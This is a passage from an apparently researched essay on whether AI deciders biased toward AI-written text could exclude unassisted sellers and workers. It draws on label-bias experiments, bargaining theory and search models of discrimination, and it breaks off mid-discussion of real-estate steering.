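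Correct authorship labels made the AI models choose GPT-4's text about 20 points less often, and swapped labels made them choose it about 15 points more often. The difference between the two labeled conditions was 34 points for AI models and 14 for people. To check whether Queneau's fame was responsible, Haverals and Martin credited the AI text to "an award-winning AI" and the other text to an unnamed human, and then used plain labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"). The pattern stayed the same. In a further experiment, 14 models judged stories by all 14 of them, and text with an AI label was chosen less often whichever model had written it.

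Other studies of labels found effects in the same direction but suggest that they are smaller outside literature. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, an article about research by Germani and Spitale, reports that most models agreed slightly less with an argument when it was attributed to another AI. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges gave an average score of about 4.9 to work labeled as their own and about 4.5 to matched work labeled as another's. The work's actual source made almost no difference to the score.

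A decider can favor AI prose and still dislike text labeled as AI-written. A model can respond to fluent, familiar wording without identifying who wrote it, while a label may evoke what people have written about machine writing, much of it unflattering. Haverals and Martin think that models learned people's prejudice against AI creativity in training, partly through the human ratings that developers use to shape the models' behavior, but their experiment does not test this explanation.

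A human-authorship label would protect unassisted sellers only on a marketplace that could verify it. The woman with the desk could add a line to her listing saying that she wrote it herself, but a rival could ask a chatbot to add the same line. In the swapped condition, the AI models chose GPT-4's text 64 percent of the time because they relied on a false label. Even if labels were verified, nobody has shown that they matter as much for a desk listing as for a sonnet.

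### Dividing points and money

A stated identity can also affect how deciders treat the other party. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a classic social psychology design in which people favor their own group even when the groups are meaningless. They randomly divided 64 AI agents, all copies of a small OpenAI model playing students at the same school, into two groups. An agent then had to choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two other students, with none for itself.

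In one version of the task, the choices ranged from 18 points for the first student and 6 for the second to 7 for the first and 18 for the second, with an even split of 12 each in between. When both students belonged to the same group, the agents' choices centered on the even split. When one student came from each group, the agents tended to favor the one from their own. This happened in all three versions of the task, which differed in how much the other student lost for each point the favored student gained.

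Wang and colleagues then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of people. The favoritism the agents had shown toward their own group when the groups were arbitrary disappeared in all three versions.

This is weak evidence against the idea that AI agents side with one another against people they know to be human. The people existed only as words in a prompt, and one small model played every agent. The agents also had nothing to gain or lose. An agent that buys desks for a hotel chain has a principal who wants a low price, so it may bargain hard with a person even if it would split points evenly between strangers.

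People were less even-handed toward partners they believed to be AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. Each group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. The points were worth money, but their value fell to zero over two minutes. Each group played ten rounds with the same members, and each player received a bonus from one round chosen at random.

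Every player was a person, but some appeared on their opponents' screens as AI. Players did not know their own labels, so any difference in earnings between those labeled AI and the rest must have come from how others treated them, apart from chance and possible differences in who dropped out. When asked at the end, only about 9 percent of players said they had doubted that the AI opponents were really AI.

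In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labeled human. Players labeled AI were included in the final deal in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for players labeled human. When included, they earned 87 pence on average, while players labeled human earned almost a pound. Worse terms account for roughly 11 pence of the 15-pence gap, and being left out accounts for the other 4. Godazgar and colleagues put the shares at 71 and 29 percent.

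Most of the loss therefore came from smaller shares rather than exclusion. Players who appeared as AI were usually included in the deal but received less from it, even when all three players had agreed to the division. The difference began with the opening offers. Players who appeared as human, and who faced one opponent of each kind, offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players who appeared as AI made a similar distinction, which is unsurprising because they were people who did not know their own label. The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds.

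Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether saying that an AI acts for a person narrows the gap. They told some groups that the AI players might be independent agents, and others that players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The gap was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second. This is no clear reduction, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with both a reduction of about 8 pence, half the gap, and an increase of about 7 pence.

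The experiment does not show why people made lower offers. They may have expected an AI to accept less, or they may have felt that it had a weaker claim to a fair share. If they were only guessing how an AI would bargain, an agent that held out for more might teach them to offer more. Godazgar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the difference in treatment shrank when AI partners behaved fairly, so the penalty may depend on how the AI behaves. All the players in their own experiment were people, so real AI agents might do better or worse.

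### From choices to lost income

Whether bias would hurt or help the woman with the desk likely depends on who is choosing and what they know. A buyer's assistant that reads unlabeled listings might pass over hers, if it behaves like the models of 2024. It might favor hers if the marketplace labeled AI-written text. A human buyer who reads the listings himself may prefer hers, since the research assistants chose AI-written product descriptions only about a third of the time. If her rival sends an agent that discloses it is AI, a human buyer may offer the rival less than he would offer her.

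Unlabeled text matters most for the exclusion hypothesis because most listings are unlabeled. It also has the strongest evidence of AI-favoring bias, but that evidence comes from older models. The tests with labels and bargaining partners mostly point toward human advantage or equal treatment. They apply where the law or a platform requires AI systems to identify themselves.

None of these studies measured income that anyone lost in a real market. Laurito and colleagues' models recommended products that nobody then bought, and Xu and colleagues simulated their shortlists. Godazgar and colleagues' players bargained for real money, but only for bonuses of at most about three pounds. The closest evidence on actual hiring may be research by Wiles and co-authors, cited by Xu and colleagues, which found that algorithmic help with résumés led to more hires. That help also improved the writing, so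 assisted applicants may have been hired at least partly because employers could understand them better.

The size of the loss is hard to estimate from the experiments because they kept everything except the writing as equal as possible. A preference for AI prose can decide nearly every choice between two descriptions of the same desk and still have little effect when one desk costs ten dollars less. None of the three product, paper and film tests varied the price to see how large a discount would outweigh the prose. But an assistant that names only one product sends no buyers to the runner-up, so an unassisted seller could lose many sales to even a slight preference if most of her rivals' desks were about as good as hers. A marketplace could measure the loss by randomly giving real listings a human or an AI description and recording which desks sold, to whom and for how much.

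## How being passed over weakens a person's bargaining position

The experiments counted how often an option wasn't chosen, but a seller whom many buyers pass over can also get less for the desks she does sell. If most buyers' assistants skip her listing, she has few other buyers to turn to, so the next one who wants her desk can offer little for it, even if he has no preference for AI prose.

### Outside options and the Nash split

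An outside option is what a party can expect to get if the current negotiation fails. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) uses the sale of a house to explain how outside options affect a price. Aruna would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a gain of £20,000 for them to share. If they are equally patient and neither has an outside option, they will probably settle on £60,000.

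Now suppose the housing market might pick up any day and end their talks. Aruna would then sell to somebody else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would find another house that left him £7,000 better off. Neither will accept less than these amounts from the deal, which leaves only £10,000 to bargain over. Splitting that equally gives a price of £58,000. If Aruna's fallback were worth £8,000 instead of £3,000, the price would be £60,500, even though the house and its value to Mohan are the same.

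This rule, under which each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left, is the simplest case of the Nash bargaining solution. It comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose work in the early 1950s began the formal theory of bargaining, according to Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*. In Nash's general version, the two sides settle on the price that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

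(price − seller's lowest acceptable price) × (buyer's highest acceptable price − price)

Both limits already include the fallbacks, so they are £53,000 and £63,000 in the second version of the house sale. The product is largest halfway between them if an extra pound matters equally to both sides. If one party is more risk-averse than the other, that party gets less than half.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the bargainers' gains, to the way real people haggle. It models bargainers who take turns making offers. In one version they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome of both versions approaches Nash's solution.

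### A seller whom some buyers refuse

The following example applies the equal split to a seller who meets many buyers in turn. Its numbers are invented for illustration. The example is similar to, but simpler than, the markets in Rubinstein and Wolinsky's *Equilibrium in a Market with Sequential Bargaining* (1985), where traders meet in random pairs and bargain.

Suppose a woman has a desk that is worth 100 to any buyer and nothing to her. She meets one buyer per period, and he is willing to deal with her with probability a. If he refuses, she waits for the next one. A sale in the next period is worth d times as much to her as the same sale now, where d, the discount factor, is below 1. A buyer who doesn't make a deal with her gets nothing.

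Let V be the value she can expect from the market just before she meets a buyer. If the talks fail, she is back in that position one period later, so waiting is worth dV to her. A deal creates 100, of which dV only replaces what she gives up by not waiting. She gets dV plus half of the rest:

price = dV + (100 − dV)/2 = 50 + dV/2

With probability a she gets this price, and otherwise she has only the value of waiting:

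V = a(50 + dV/2) + (1 − a)dV

Solving for V gives:

V = 50a / (1 − d(1 − a/2))

The table shows the results for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Buyers who will deal with her | Average meetings until a sale | Price when she sells | Her expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Half | 2 | 84.6 | 76.9 |
| One in five | 5 | 73.7 | 52.6 |

If every buyer will deal with her, she sells at the first meeting, so her price and her expected value are the same. If four in five refuse her, she waits longer and also gets 17 less when she sells. The buyer who pays her 73.7 has no bias. He pays less than in the first row because waiting for another buyer is now worth 47.4 to her, down from 81.8. He would pay the same to an assisted seller with equally poor prospects.

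Her loss comes from both the longer wait and the lower price. If she still got 90.9 from the buyers who accept her, the longer wait alone would reduce her expected value to 64.9. The lower price reduces it further, to 52.6. About a third of her loss therefore comes through buyers who don't discriminate and so wouldn't violate a ban on biased software.

### Search models of discrimination

Economists who study hiring discrimination reached the same conclusion decades ago. *Discrimination in an Equilibrium Search Model* (Black, 1995) describes a theoretical market in which only unprejudiced firms hire minority workers, yet these workers earn less than others whenever any employer has a distaste for hiring them.

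*Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann, 2011) sets out a simple version of Black's model. Workers and firms meet at random, all workers are equally productive, and every search costs the worker a fixed amount. Some firms refuse black workers at any wage. The others make a take-it-or-leave-it wage offer, which can differ by race. The worker privately learns how much she would like the job, then decides whether to accept.

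If a tenth of firms refuse to hire black workers, those workers get nine offers from every ten searches, so each offer takes more searching to find. They therefore accept jobs and wages that white workers would turn down. An unprejudiced firm gains by offering them less, because they are more likely to accept a low offer. The firm and the worker do not bargain, so the result does not depend on Nash's equal split.

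The effect, and especially its size, depends on the other assumptions. Lang and Lehmann found that, for some plausible values, black workers' wages fall by 10 percent, from 11.0 to 9.9, when one firm in ten refuses to hire them. In the desk example, the price falls by less than 1 percent, from 90.9 to 90.1, when one buyer in ten refuses. Neither figure is a forecast for an actual market.

*An equilibrium search-matching model of discrimination* (Rosén 1997) explains discrimination without assuming any prejudice. As Lang and Lehmann describe the model, each job seeker hears of at most one vacancy at a time and knows how productive she would be in it, but the firm does not. The firm chooses one applicant and then pays a fixed share of what that worker produces. If firms choose black applicants less often, a black job seeker who expects few chances will apply even for jobs that suit her poorly.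 Firms can then correctly expect black applicants to be a worse fit on average, which gives them a reason to prefer white ones. Equal treatment is possible in this model but unstable, because if any firm slightly prefers one group, all the others have a reason to do the same.

In Rosén's model, workers who are passed over earn less because they end up in jobs that suit them less well, and their outside options do not affect their share. The model therefore supports the related claim that frequent refusals can create a real difference in quality where none existed. A translator whom screening software keeps rejecting might start applying for legal work she knows little about, and her poor results would then seem to justify the software. Lang and Lehmann built a variant with Nash bargaining, in which poor outside options do lower pay. With the numbers they chose, black workers earn 10 percent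 less than white workers, and only 56 percent of the jobs they take last, compared with all of the jobs white workers take. The lower pay partly counteracts discrimination by making black workers more profitable to hire, and for some parameter values equal treatment is stable.

Rosén (2003), in *Search, bargaining, and employer discrimination*, found that when firms and workers bargain over wages, firms that discriminate to some degree can earn the highest profits. This offers a reply to critics of models like Black's, who ask why unprejudiced rivals don't cheaply hire the good workers that refusing firms pass up, earn more, and eventually drive those firms out. Exclusion of sellers may also be slow to correct, for a simpler reason. A man whose assistant skips a cheap desk pays more than he had to, but he never sees the listing, so he has no reason to blame the assistant.

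Another criticism is that such models need too many prejudiced employers. Lang and Lehmann calculate that at least a quarter of jobs would have to be at firms that refuse black workers to explain how much longer black men stay unemployed, and they think strong prejudice is rarer than that. The objection has less force for software, because a quarter of buyers might use the same assistant, without each having to hold the prejudice separately as employers would. The five models in the product experiments also shared a preference for AI prose, so switching assistants might not have helped.

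More recently, Murali and Yang (2025), in *Macroeconomics of Racial Disparities*, used a search model with prejudiced and unprejudiced firms to estimate that discriminatory hiring accounts for 57 percent of the US unemployment gap between black and white workers and 48 percent of the gap in average wages. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for people who deal without AI help.

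### Telling exclusion from displacement

Competitive displacement can cost a seller about as much. Suppose every buyer is willing to deal with the woman, but her desk is worth only 58 to them because it is scratched. She then sells it at the first meeting for 52.7, so that is also her expected value. This is almost the same as the 52.6 she could expect if the desk were perfect but four in five buyers refused to deal with her.

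Sales records would show the excluded seller trading rarely, at a fairly good price, and the outcompeted seller, whose desk is scratched, trading at once for much less. But the excluded seller gets a smaller share of what her desk is worth to the buyer. She gets 74 percent, while the outcompeted seller gets 91 percent because she could have sold to anybody else next.

Looking only at a marketplace's prices would therefore underestimate the harm of exclusion. The price falls by 19 percent between the first and last rows of the table, but the seller's expected value falls by 42 percent. Black similarly concludes that wage gaps understate how much discrimination harms workers.

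Unequal treatment within a single negotiation can also show up in how long it takes rather than in the final price. Lang and Lehmann describe an experiment by John List at a sports card show, in which people tried to buy a particular baseball card for as little as possible. Dealers' opening prices were about 30 percent higher for women, nonwhite buyers and older buyers than for young white men. Experienced buyers in these groups got final prices similar to those the young white men got, but they had to bargain longer.

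Delays can even give a rough idea of how many deciders refuse. Lang and Lehmann take figures from Bowlus and Eckstein, in which the median spell of unemployment was 22.15 weeks for white high school graduates and 29.05 weeks for black ones. If the two groups heard of vacancies equally often, and black workers were no choosier about jobs, refusals must explain the delay:

share of jobs closed to black workers > 1 − 22.15/29.05 ≈ 24%

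The true share would be higher if black workers were less choosy than white workers, as Black's model predicts. A marketplace could make the same calculation. If unassisted sellers took 13 days to sell desks that assisted sellers sold in 10, at similar asking prices, then at least about 23 percent of buyers would be refusing to buy from the unassisted sellers.

A slow sale might also mean that the seller is asking too much. The marketplace could check by lowering the price of randomly chosen listings. The discount should bring back buyers who left because of the price, but not buyers whose software never considered the listing. A bias that a discount can overcome would produce a response somewhere in between.

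This method works less well if people can tell in advance who will refuse them. *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers* (Lang, Manove and Dickens, 2005) models a labor market in which employers must pay the wage they advertise and each worker can apply for only one job. Employers with both white and black applicants choose a white one, even if their preference is very slight. Black workers therefore apply only for jobs that pay too little to attract white applicants.

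In Lang and Lehmann's formula for the resulting gap, black workers' wages, as a fraction of white workers' wages, equal the probability that a white worker's application succeeds. If the better-paying firms get one white applicant each on average, that probability is about 63 percent, so a preference that can be close to zero makes black workers earn about 37 percent less. In the model, black workers also find work sooner than white workers, which contradicts the employment data.

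An unassisted person selling a desk might likewise avoid marketplaces she knew used biased assistants, and sell somewhere with fewer or poorer buyers. The desk would sell quickly, at a low price. Although she had moved to avoid the bias, her sales record would look like that of a seller who had lost a fair contest.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

A patient seller loses less when some buyers refuse to deal with her. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the woman whom four in five buyers refuse gets 95.4 for her desk, compared with 99.0 if nobody refused. Muthoo observes that poor people are typically less patient in negotiations because they need the money sooner. The same bias would therefore cost an unassisted person more if her rent were due on Friday than if she had savings.

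Being passed over also does less harm when most buyers are unbiased. In the example, if one buyer in ten refuses to deal with her, the price barely changes, because she can expect to meet a willing buyer almost immediately. The harm grows quickly only when refusals are common, so it is more useful to estimate the share of decision-makers who are biased than to prove again that some are.

Her position is worse when buyers have good alternatives. Suppose each buyer could gain 40 elsewhere. He would then pay at most 60 for her desk, and every amount in the table would fall by two fifths. The seller whom four in five buyers refuse would get 44.2, still 19 percent less than a seller whom nobody refuses. In this version, the buyers' alternatives further reduce what she gets but don't widen the proportional gap.

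Competing listings can weaken an unassisted seller's bargaining position by making refusals more common. A buyer who would lose 26 by passing her over has a reason to ignore a slight preference for AI prose, but if the next listing offers the same desk at the same price, he loses nothing by following that preference. He can also use one seller's offer to get better terms from another. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, studied a seller with fewer goods than there are buyers and found that she can get better terms from some buyers by threatening to trade with one who was left out. A buyer who needs one desk and has ten offers is in a similar position.

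The equal split is open to more serious doubt. Muthoo distinguishes a fallback that takes effect if talks collapse by accident from an offer that one party could choose to accept at any time. If Aruna and Mohan would agree on £60,000 anyway, a fixed offer of £59,000 from another buyer does not raise her price, because Mohan knows she would not turn down £60,000 to take it. On this principle, an outside option counts only if a bargainer would actually take it. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the principle predicted people's behavior well compared with the usual Nash calculation.

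This principle would remove the main result of the desk example. If haggling took hardly any time and the two sides were equally patient, the price would be 50 no matter how many other buyers refused her. Waiting would never be worth more than 50 to her, so she could not credibly threaten to leave. Refusals by four buyers in five would still reduce her expected value from 50 to about 36, but only by making her wait. The assumption that the two sides split equally whatever exceeds the value of waiting fits better when talks often collapse for reasons neither side controls. This may be true of a buyer's assistant that handles many sellers and drops conversations, though nobody seems to have tested it.

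Evidence from wages is mixed. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. Nash bargaining predicts that wages rise by 24 to 48 cents for every extra dollar of benefits, but they rose by less than one cent, even for workers with low wages or long expected unemployment.

Other jobs seem to matter more than benefits, perhaps because a worker who threatens to quit usually plans to work elsewhere. Caldwell and Danieli, in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, estimate that differences in outside options explain 20 percent of the earnings gap between men and women in Germany, and that 10 percent more options lead to 1.7 percent higher wages. Bidner and Sand (2023), in *Pay Gaps and Outside Wages*, attribute half of the unexplained gender wage gap in the United States between 1980 and 2010 to differences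 in what similar workers earned in other jobs.

These results support the mechanism but suggest its effect is modest unless a person loses a large share of her options. She must also use the options she has, because someone who never mentions them when negotiating may get no more than someone who has none. Gülümser, Fredriksson and Hensvik (2025), in *Outside Job Opportunities and the Gender Gap in Pay*, found that better outside options were associated with faster wage growth within a job for Swedish men but not for Swedish women. Men and women had outside offers of the same quality and were about equally likely to change jobs in response, so the researchers attribute the difference to how the two groups negotiate.

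### Strikes and boycotts

People with weak outside options can sometimes gain leverage by withdrawing together. A firm can easily replace one worker who walks out, but a whole workforce can stop production. How much leverage the workers gain depends on how long each side can hold out. Muthoo notes that a large strike fund strengthens a union, while a large stock of finished goods strengthens the firm. His example is Britain under Margaret Thatcher, when the Coal Board built up a year's worth of coal to defeat the miners' union. Although the miners were as good at mining as before, the country could do without them until that coal ran out.

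A union can also raise its members' expectations so high that its negotiators would lose their positions if they settled for less. Muthoo takes this tactic from the economist Thomas Schelling. It too works only if the employer would rather pay than go without the workers.

Withdrawing does little for people whom the other side already refuses to deal with. If every unassisted seller in the example left the market, the four buyers in five who refuse them would lose nothing. The fifth would lose the 26.3 he gains by buying from them, or 17.2 if he could buy the same desk from an assisted seller at 90.9. The boycott would therefore hurt only the buyers who had treated unassisted sellers fairly. Rejected job applicants have the same problem, since an employer loses nothing when people he never meant to hire withhold their work.

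Excluded workers can also weaken a strike by others. Muthoo remarks that people who have long been out of work may accept almost any wage. An employer whose software normally filters out unassisted applicants could switch off the filter during a strike and hire them as replacements. He would then have a better outside option than his striking staff expected.

People excluded from one kind of dealing can still have leverage in another. The woman whose listings go unread is also a shopper, and if she and many other customers spent their money elsewhere until the marketplace changed its assistant, it would lose sales. She may also have leverage at work if her employer depends on what she does. But a boycott requires shoppers with money to spend, and a strike requires workers who are hard to replace. If people had lost both their income and their usefulness to employers, they could withdraw from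 the market and no one would have to offer them better terms.

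## Whether exclusion is a separate route or a case of competitive displacement

If a marketplace stopped its software from favoring AI prose, the woman selling the desk would get her buyers back, but the change would not help a translator whose clients have found a program that translates as well as she does for a tenth of the price. Fixing biased decision-makers would prevent losses that competition would never have caused if exclusion is a separate route to disempowerment, but would at best delay losses that are coming anyway if exclusion is just a form of competitive displacement.

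### The argument for a separate route

The argument that exclusion is separate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI deciders pass over unassisted people whose offers are as good as the ones they choose.
2. People whom enough deciders pass over lose economic standing and bargaining leverage.
3. Those people cannot solve the problem by doing better work or charging less.
4. People can therefore lose out even in markets where they are still competitive.

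There is fair evidence that some deciders pass over equally good offers when models from 2024 or earlier read unlabeled text, but little evidence of this in other cases. For the argument to hold, the bias must also run mostly one way across the deciders the woman actually meets. If half of buyers' assistants favored AI prose and half favored human prose, some would pass her over but others would seek her out, and she might sell her desk as quickly as before.

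The claim about lost standing and leverage also depends on how common refusals are, since a few barely change what a seller can expect. Laurito and colleagues think small losses could compound. A seller who loses business has less money to put into the next batch of desks. AI agents that mostly deal with similar agents may form networks of regular partners that leave people out. A gap that began with bias can also give later deciders an accurate statistical reason to avoid the people who fell behind. These effects are familiar from research on racial discrimination, but nobody has yet observed them among people who deal without AI help.

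The claim that better or cheaper work would not solve the problem is the weakest of the three. None of the experiments on product descriptions varied the price, so they cannot show that a discount would fail. An assistant told to find a cheap desk would presumably find one for ten dollars, however plain the listing. A more believable version is that an unassisted seller has to offer more than her rivals to get the same treatment. This supports a weaker conclusion, that unassisted people who are just as competitive as their rivals earn less than those rivals, and that those who are only slightly better may get nothing for it.

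### A bias with a price

Gary Becker's model of taste-based discrimination puts a number on how much more a person has to offer. He called it the discrimination coefficient, d. A prejudiced employer behaves as though a worker's wage were higher than it is, and a biased buying assistant could treat a seller's price the same way:

price as the decider treats it = actual price × (1 + d)

Suppose d is 0.25 and an assisted seller asks $100 for a desk. If the woman also asks $100 for hers, the assistant treats it as a $125 desk and picks the other one. She has to lower her price to $80 for the assistant to treat the two desks as equally priced. When d is zero, there is no bias. As d grows, she has to offer a larger discount, until the assistant in effect refuses to deal with her at any price she could accept.

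Seen this way, the bias is a handicap in an ordinary competition. A seller fifty miles away is also at a disadvantage, because the buyer has to pay for delivery, but we wouldn't call distance a separate route to disempowerment. The standard account of displacement already includes some such handicaps. In the January 2025 version of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems face few comparable costs, and they list this as one incentive for firms to adopt AI. A 25 percent payroll charge would affect an employer's choice between a person and a machine just as a coefficient of 0.25 would. If the payroll charge counts as part of displacement, it is not obvious why the bias shouldn't.

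One difference between exclusion and competitive displacement is who gains from the choice. An employer who replaces a clerk to avoid payroll charges saves that money. A buyer whose assistant turns down an $85 desk and picks an identical one for $100 loses $15. Someone has to pay for delivery and pensions, so sparing one person the costs of distance or payroll charges would shift them to someone else. Removing the assistant's bias would leave both the buyer and the woman selling the $85 desk better off.

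A handicap can also become exclusion when a person cannot lower her price. If the woman spent $85 restoring the desk, she loses money selling it for $80, so she gives up selling desks. A job applicant whom the software undervalues by a quarter cannot make up for it by offering to work for less than the minimum wage. And a program that reads a thousand cover letters and forwards ten to a manager has rejected 990 applicants before anyone has discussed pay, so being willing to work for less does not help them. The claim that people cannot fix the problem by charging less is true in these cases.

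### The gate tax and the closed market

In Laurito and colleagues' conservative scenario, where AI systems remain assistants, an unassisted person can get around the bias and be treated fairly by paying for a good language model to write her pitch. They call this cost the "gate tax."

A fixed fee is the greatest burden for people who trade least. If a good enough model costs $20 a month, the woman with one desk to sell gives up a fifth of her $100 to subscribe for a month, while a dealer who sells fifty desks a month pays 40 cents per desk. Laurito and colleagues also worry about barriers other than money, such as lacking the education or contacts that make these tools easy to use. If the models are partly reacting to signs of race or class in human prose, the people they treat worst may also have the least access to the best models.

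The tax might be almost nothing if any chatbot will do, since many have free versions. But in the product tests, AI deciders favored GPT-4's descriptions much more strongly than GPT-3.5's, so a seller using an older model would get less protection. If deciders keep favoring text from the newest models, sellers will have to keep upgrading. Once they have all upgraded, each will have the same share of sales as before but will also have paid the fee. Laurito and colleagues call this burden an irrational distortion for society at large.

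In one speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account, and the agents or the companies behind them keep the best models to themselves. Nobody else can buy access, so someone who uses an ordinary chatbot is shut out along with people who use none.

Laurito and colleagues concede that both futures could arrive without any bias. In the first, AI help may make people's pitches clearer and more complete, so the gap between those who have it and those who don't would widen even if every decider were fair. In the second, agents might stick to other agents because they answer in seconds and can check one another's records. Laurito and colleagues still think the biased versions deserve separate discussion because they come from a defect in the deciders. That is a good reason to look for the defect, but it doesn't show how much of the harm the defect would cause. In the closed market especially,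 agents with the best models would probably outperform people at many tasks besides writing messages, so it would be hard to tell which advantage had driven people out.

The two scenarios also differ in who gains. In the conservative one, the woman loses sales to other people who used a chatbot. People as a whole lose only the gate tax, most of which goes to the companies that sell the models. This would be unfair and might widen existing inequalities, but people would still run the economy. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence as a group, and only the closed market clearly poses that risk.

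Even in a closed market of agents, some people might do well. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people keep a good deal of wealth through company shares or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. A closed market would fit this description if people owned the companies behind the agents, because they would receive income from the market without taking part in it.

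### Where published accounts of the risk begin

Kulveit and colleagues start their account of gradual disempowerment from competition, and other published accounts don't start from bias either. When Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI systems taking over decisions such as hiring, they are concerned that AI would make these decisions at all, and they do not suggest that it would judge people unfairly.

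*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each of six AI risks into a hazard, an event that the hazard leads to, and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labor, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In the fuller version of the pathway, which does not include biased deciders, AI becomes widespread because it is capable, and people lose their paid jobs and can no longer afford to live.

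This omission is weak evidence against a separate route. Chin based the pathway on the existing gradual disempowerment scenario, so the pathway is not an independent judgment about where the danger starts. Chin also presents each pathway as one possible scenario among others.

Chin's general scheme has a place for exclusion. It distinguishes risks in which AI systems succeed at something people don't want from risks in which they fail at something people do want. Displacement requires capable systems. AI-favoring bias is a failure of the second kind, since a buying assistant that skips the better desk has failed at its job. The distinction affects what people can do about each risk. Chin thinks gradual loss of control is hard to tackle at its source because people mostly want capable AI, so the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of people who lose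 their jobs. But nobody wants a biased buying assistant, so developers could try to remove the bias before releasing a model, without giving up anything their customers value.

### Telling the two apart in practice

The counterfactual test is the most direct way to check whether an unassisted seller lost most of her business to bias or to competition. It keeps the offer the same and changes only who presents it. If buyers reject the offer only when she presents it, its quality was not the reason. However, the test needs human offers that are as good as the AI ones, and these may become scarce. If machines one day translate better than people at every price, even an unbiased client will choose the machine, so bias will not change the outcome.

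The researcher can also look at how a seller regains lost business. A seller who lost a fair contest has to do better work or charge less, but one excluded by software can recover with the same offer if the software is changed or replaced. In the résumé experiments, for example, a simple instruction to the models weakened their preference for their own summaries. A price cut may also win back business for an excluded seller if it outweighs the bias, so a successful discount does not prove that her old price was too high.

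Another clue is whether people recover when a chatbot improves only how they present what they offer. If the woman's sales recover after a chatbot rewrites her listing, with the same facts and the same desk, then the desk wasn't the problem. A translator who has lost her clients to software gains nothing from having a chatbot rewrite her letters to them. The check doesn't work if the chatbot also recommends a price to the woman or answers buyers at midnight, because that improves what she offers and her recovery would fit either explanation.

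Competitive displacement lasts as long as the rival's advantage does, but competition may gradually eliminate bias. Laurito and colleagues cite Becker's result that under perfect competition the impact of biased employers disappears over time. They add that bias can persist in later economic models that include market frictions or limited rationality. No study has followed a biased AI assistant in a real market for long enough to see which happens.

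### Six months sooner, or for good

While AI systems are improving, a bias toward them makes clients switch to them sooner. Suppose clients score translation services on value for money, and a human translator now scores 20 points higher than the best AI service, which gains 10 points a year on her. An unbiased client switches to the AI service after two years, when her lead is gone. A client whose assistant adds 5 points to any AI service's score switches after eighteen months, when her lead has fallen to 5 points.

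time brought forward = bias ÷ yearly gain = 5 ÷ 10 = half a year

The result is the same for any starting lead above 5 points. If she earns $40,000 a year from clients with biased assistants, the bias costs her $20,000. She loses the rest of that income to competition, and would have lost it even without the bias.

The result depends on how fast the AI service improves. If it gained only 1 point a year, she would lose five years of work to the same bias instead of six months. Bias therefore matters least when AI overtakes people quickly, which is also when people have most to fear from displacement.

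Now suppose that the AI service stops improving when it is still 3 points behind her, perhaps because it lacks her knowledge of her clients' businesses. A fair client never switches, but the client with the biased assistant still switches after eighteen months, because the assistant scores the AI service 2 points above her. In this case, the bias permanently takes away work that she would have kept under competition alone, and her client gets a slightly worse service for as long as he uses the assistant.

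She could still win him back by improving her offer by slightly more than 2 points. If she has room to lower her price, she loses some income to the bias but keeps her trade, as Becker's coefficient implies. If she already charges the least she can live on, the bias excludes her permanently.

How much a bias against people matters depends on how many human advantages are both small and lasting. If the lasting gap between people and AI were spread evenly across a hundred kinds of work, from people being 50 points worse to 50 points better, unbiased decision-makers would choose people for fifty of them, and decision-makers with a 5-point bias would choose people for forty-five. But if people and AI ended up nearly level in most kinds of work, the same bias could exclude people from most of the work they would otherwise have kept. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

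A person's small advantage over an AI may not last once they stop practising. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in human skills when they think a task will be automated, which would speed up the automation. A translator with no clients gets out of practice and loses touch with her former clients' businesses. If her 3-point lead shrinks by a point a year, it is gone three years after a client leaves. Correcting the assistant's bias at that point would not bring the client back. Anyone comparing the two services then would think she had lost a fair contest, although she lost only because a biased assistant had kept her out of work.

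### Home sales without AI

In American home sales, intermediaries have passed over sellers for a reason unrelated to the house. The seller traditionally pays both her own agent's commission and the buyer's agent's. The buyer's agent can see the rate she offers him before deciding which houses to show, but in the years researchers have studied most closely, the buyer could not. Guiding clients away from houses that offer the agent a lower commission is called steering.

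Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Most offered the buyer's agent either 2.5 or 2 percent of the price. On a $500,000 house, the difference is $2,500, of which the agent typically keeps $1,500 and the agent's firm takes the rest. Listings that offered less than 2.5 percent were 5 percentage points less likely to sell. Those that did sell took about eight days (12 percent) longer and sold for about the same price.

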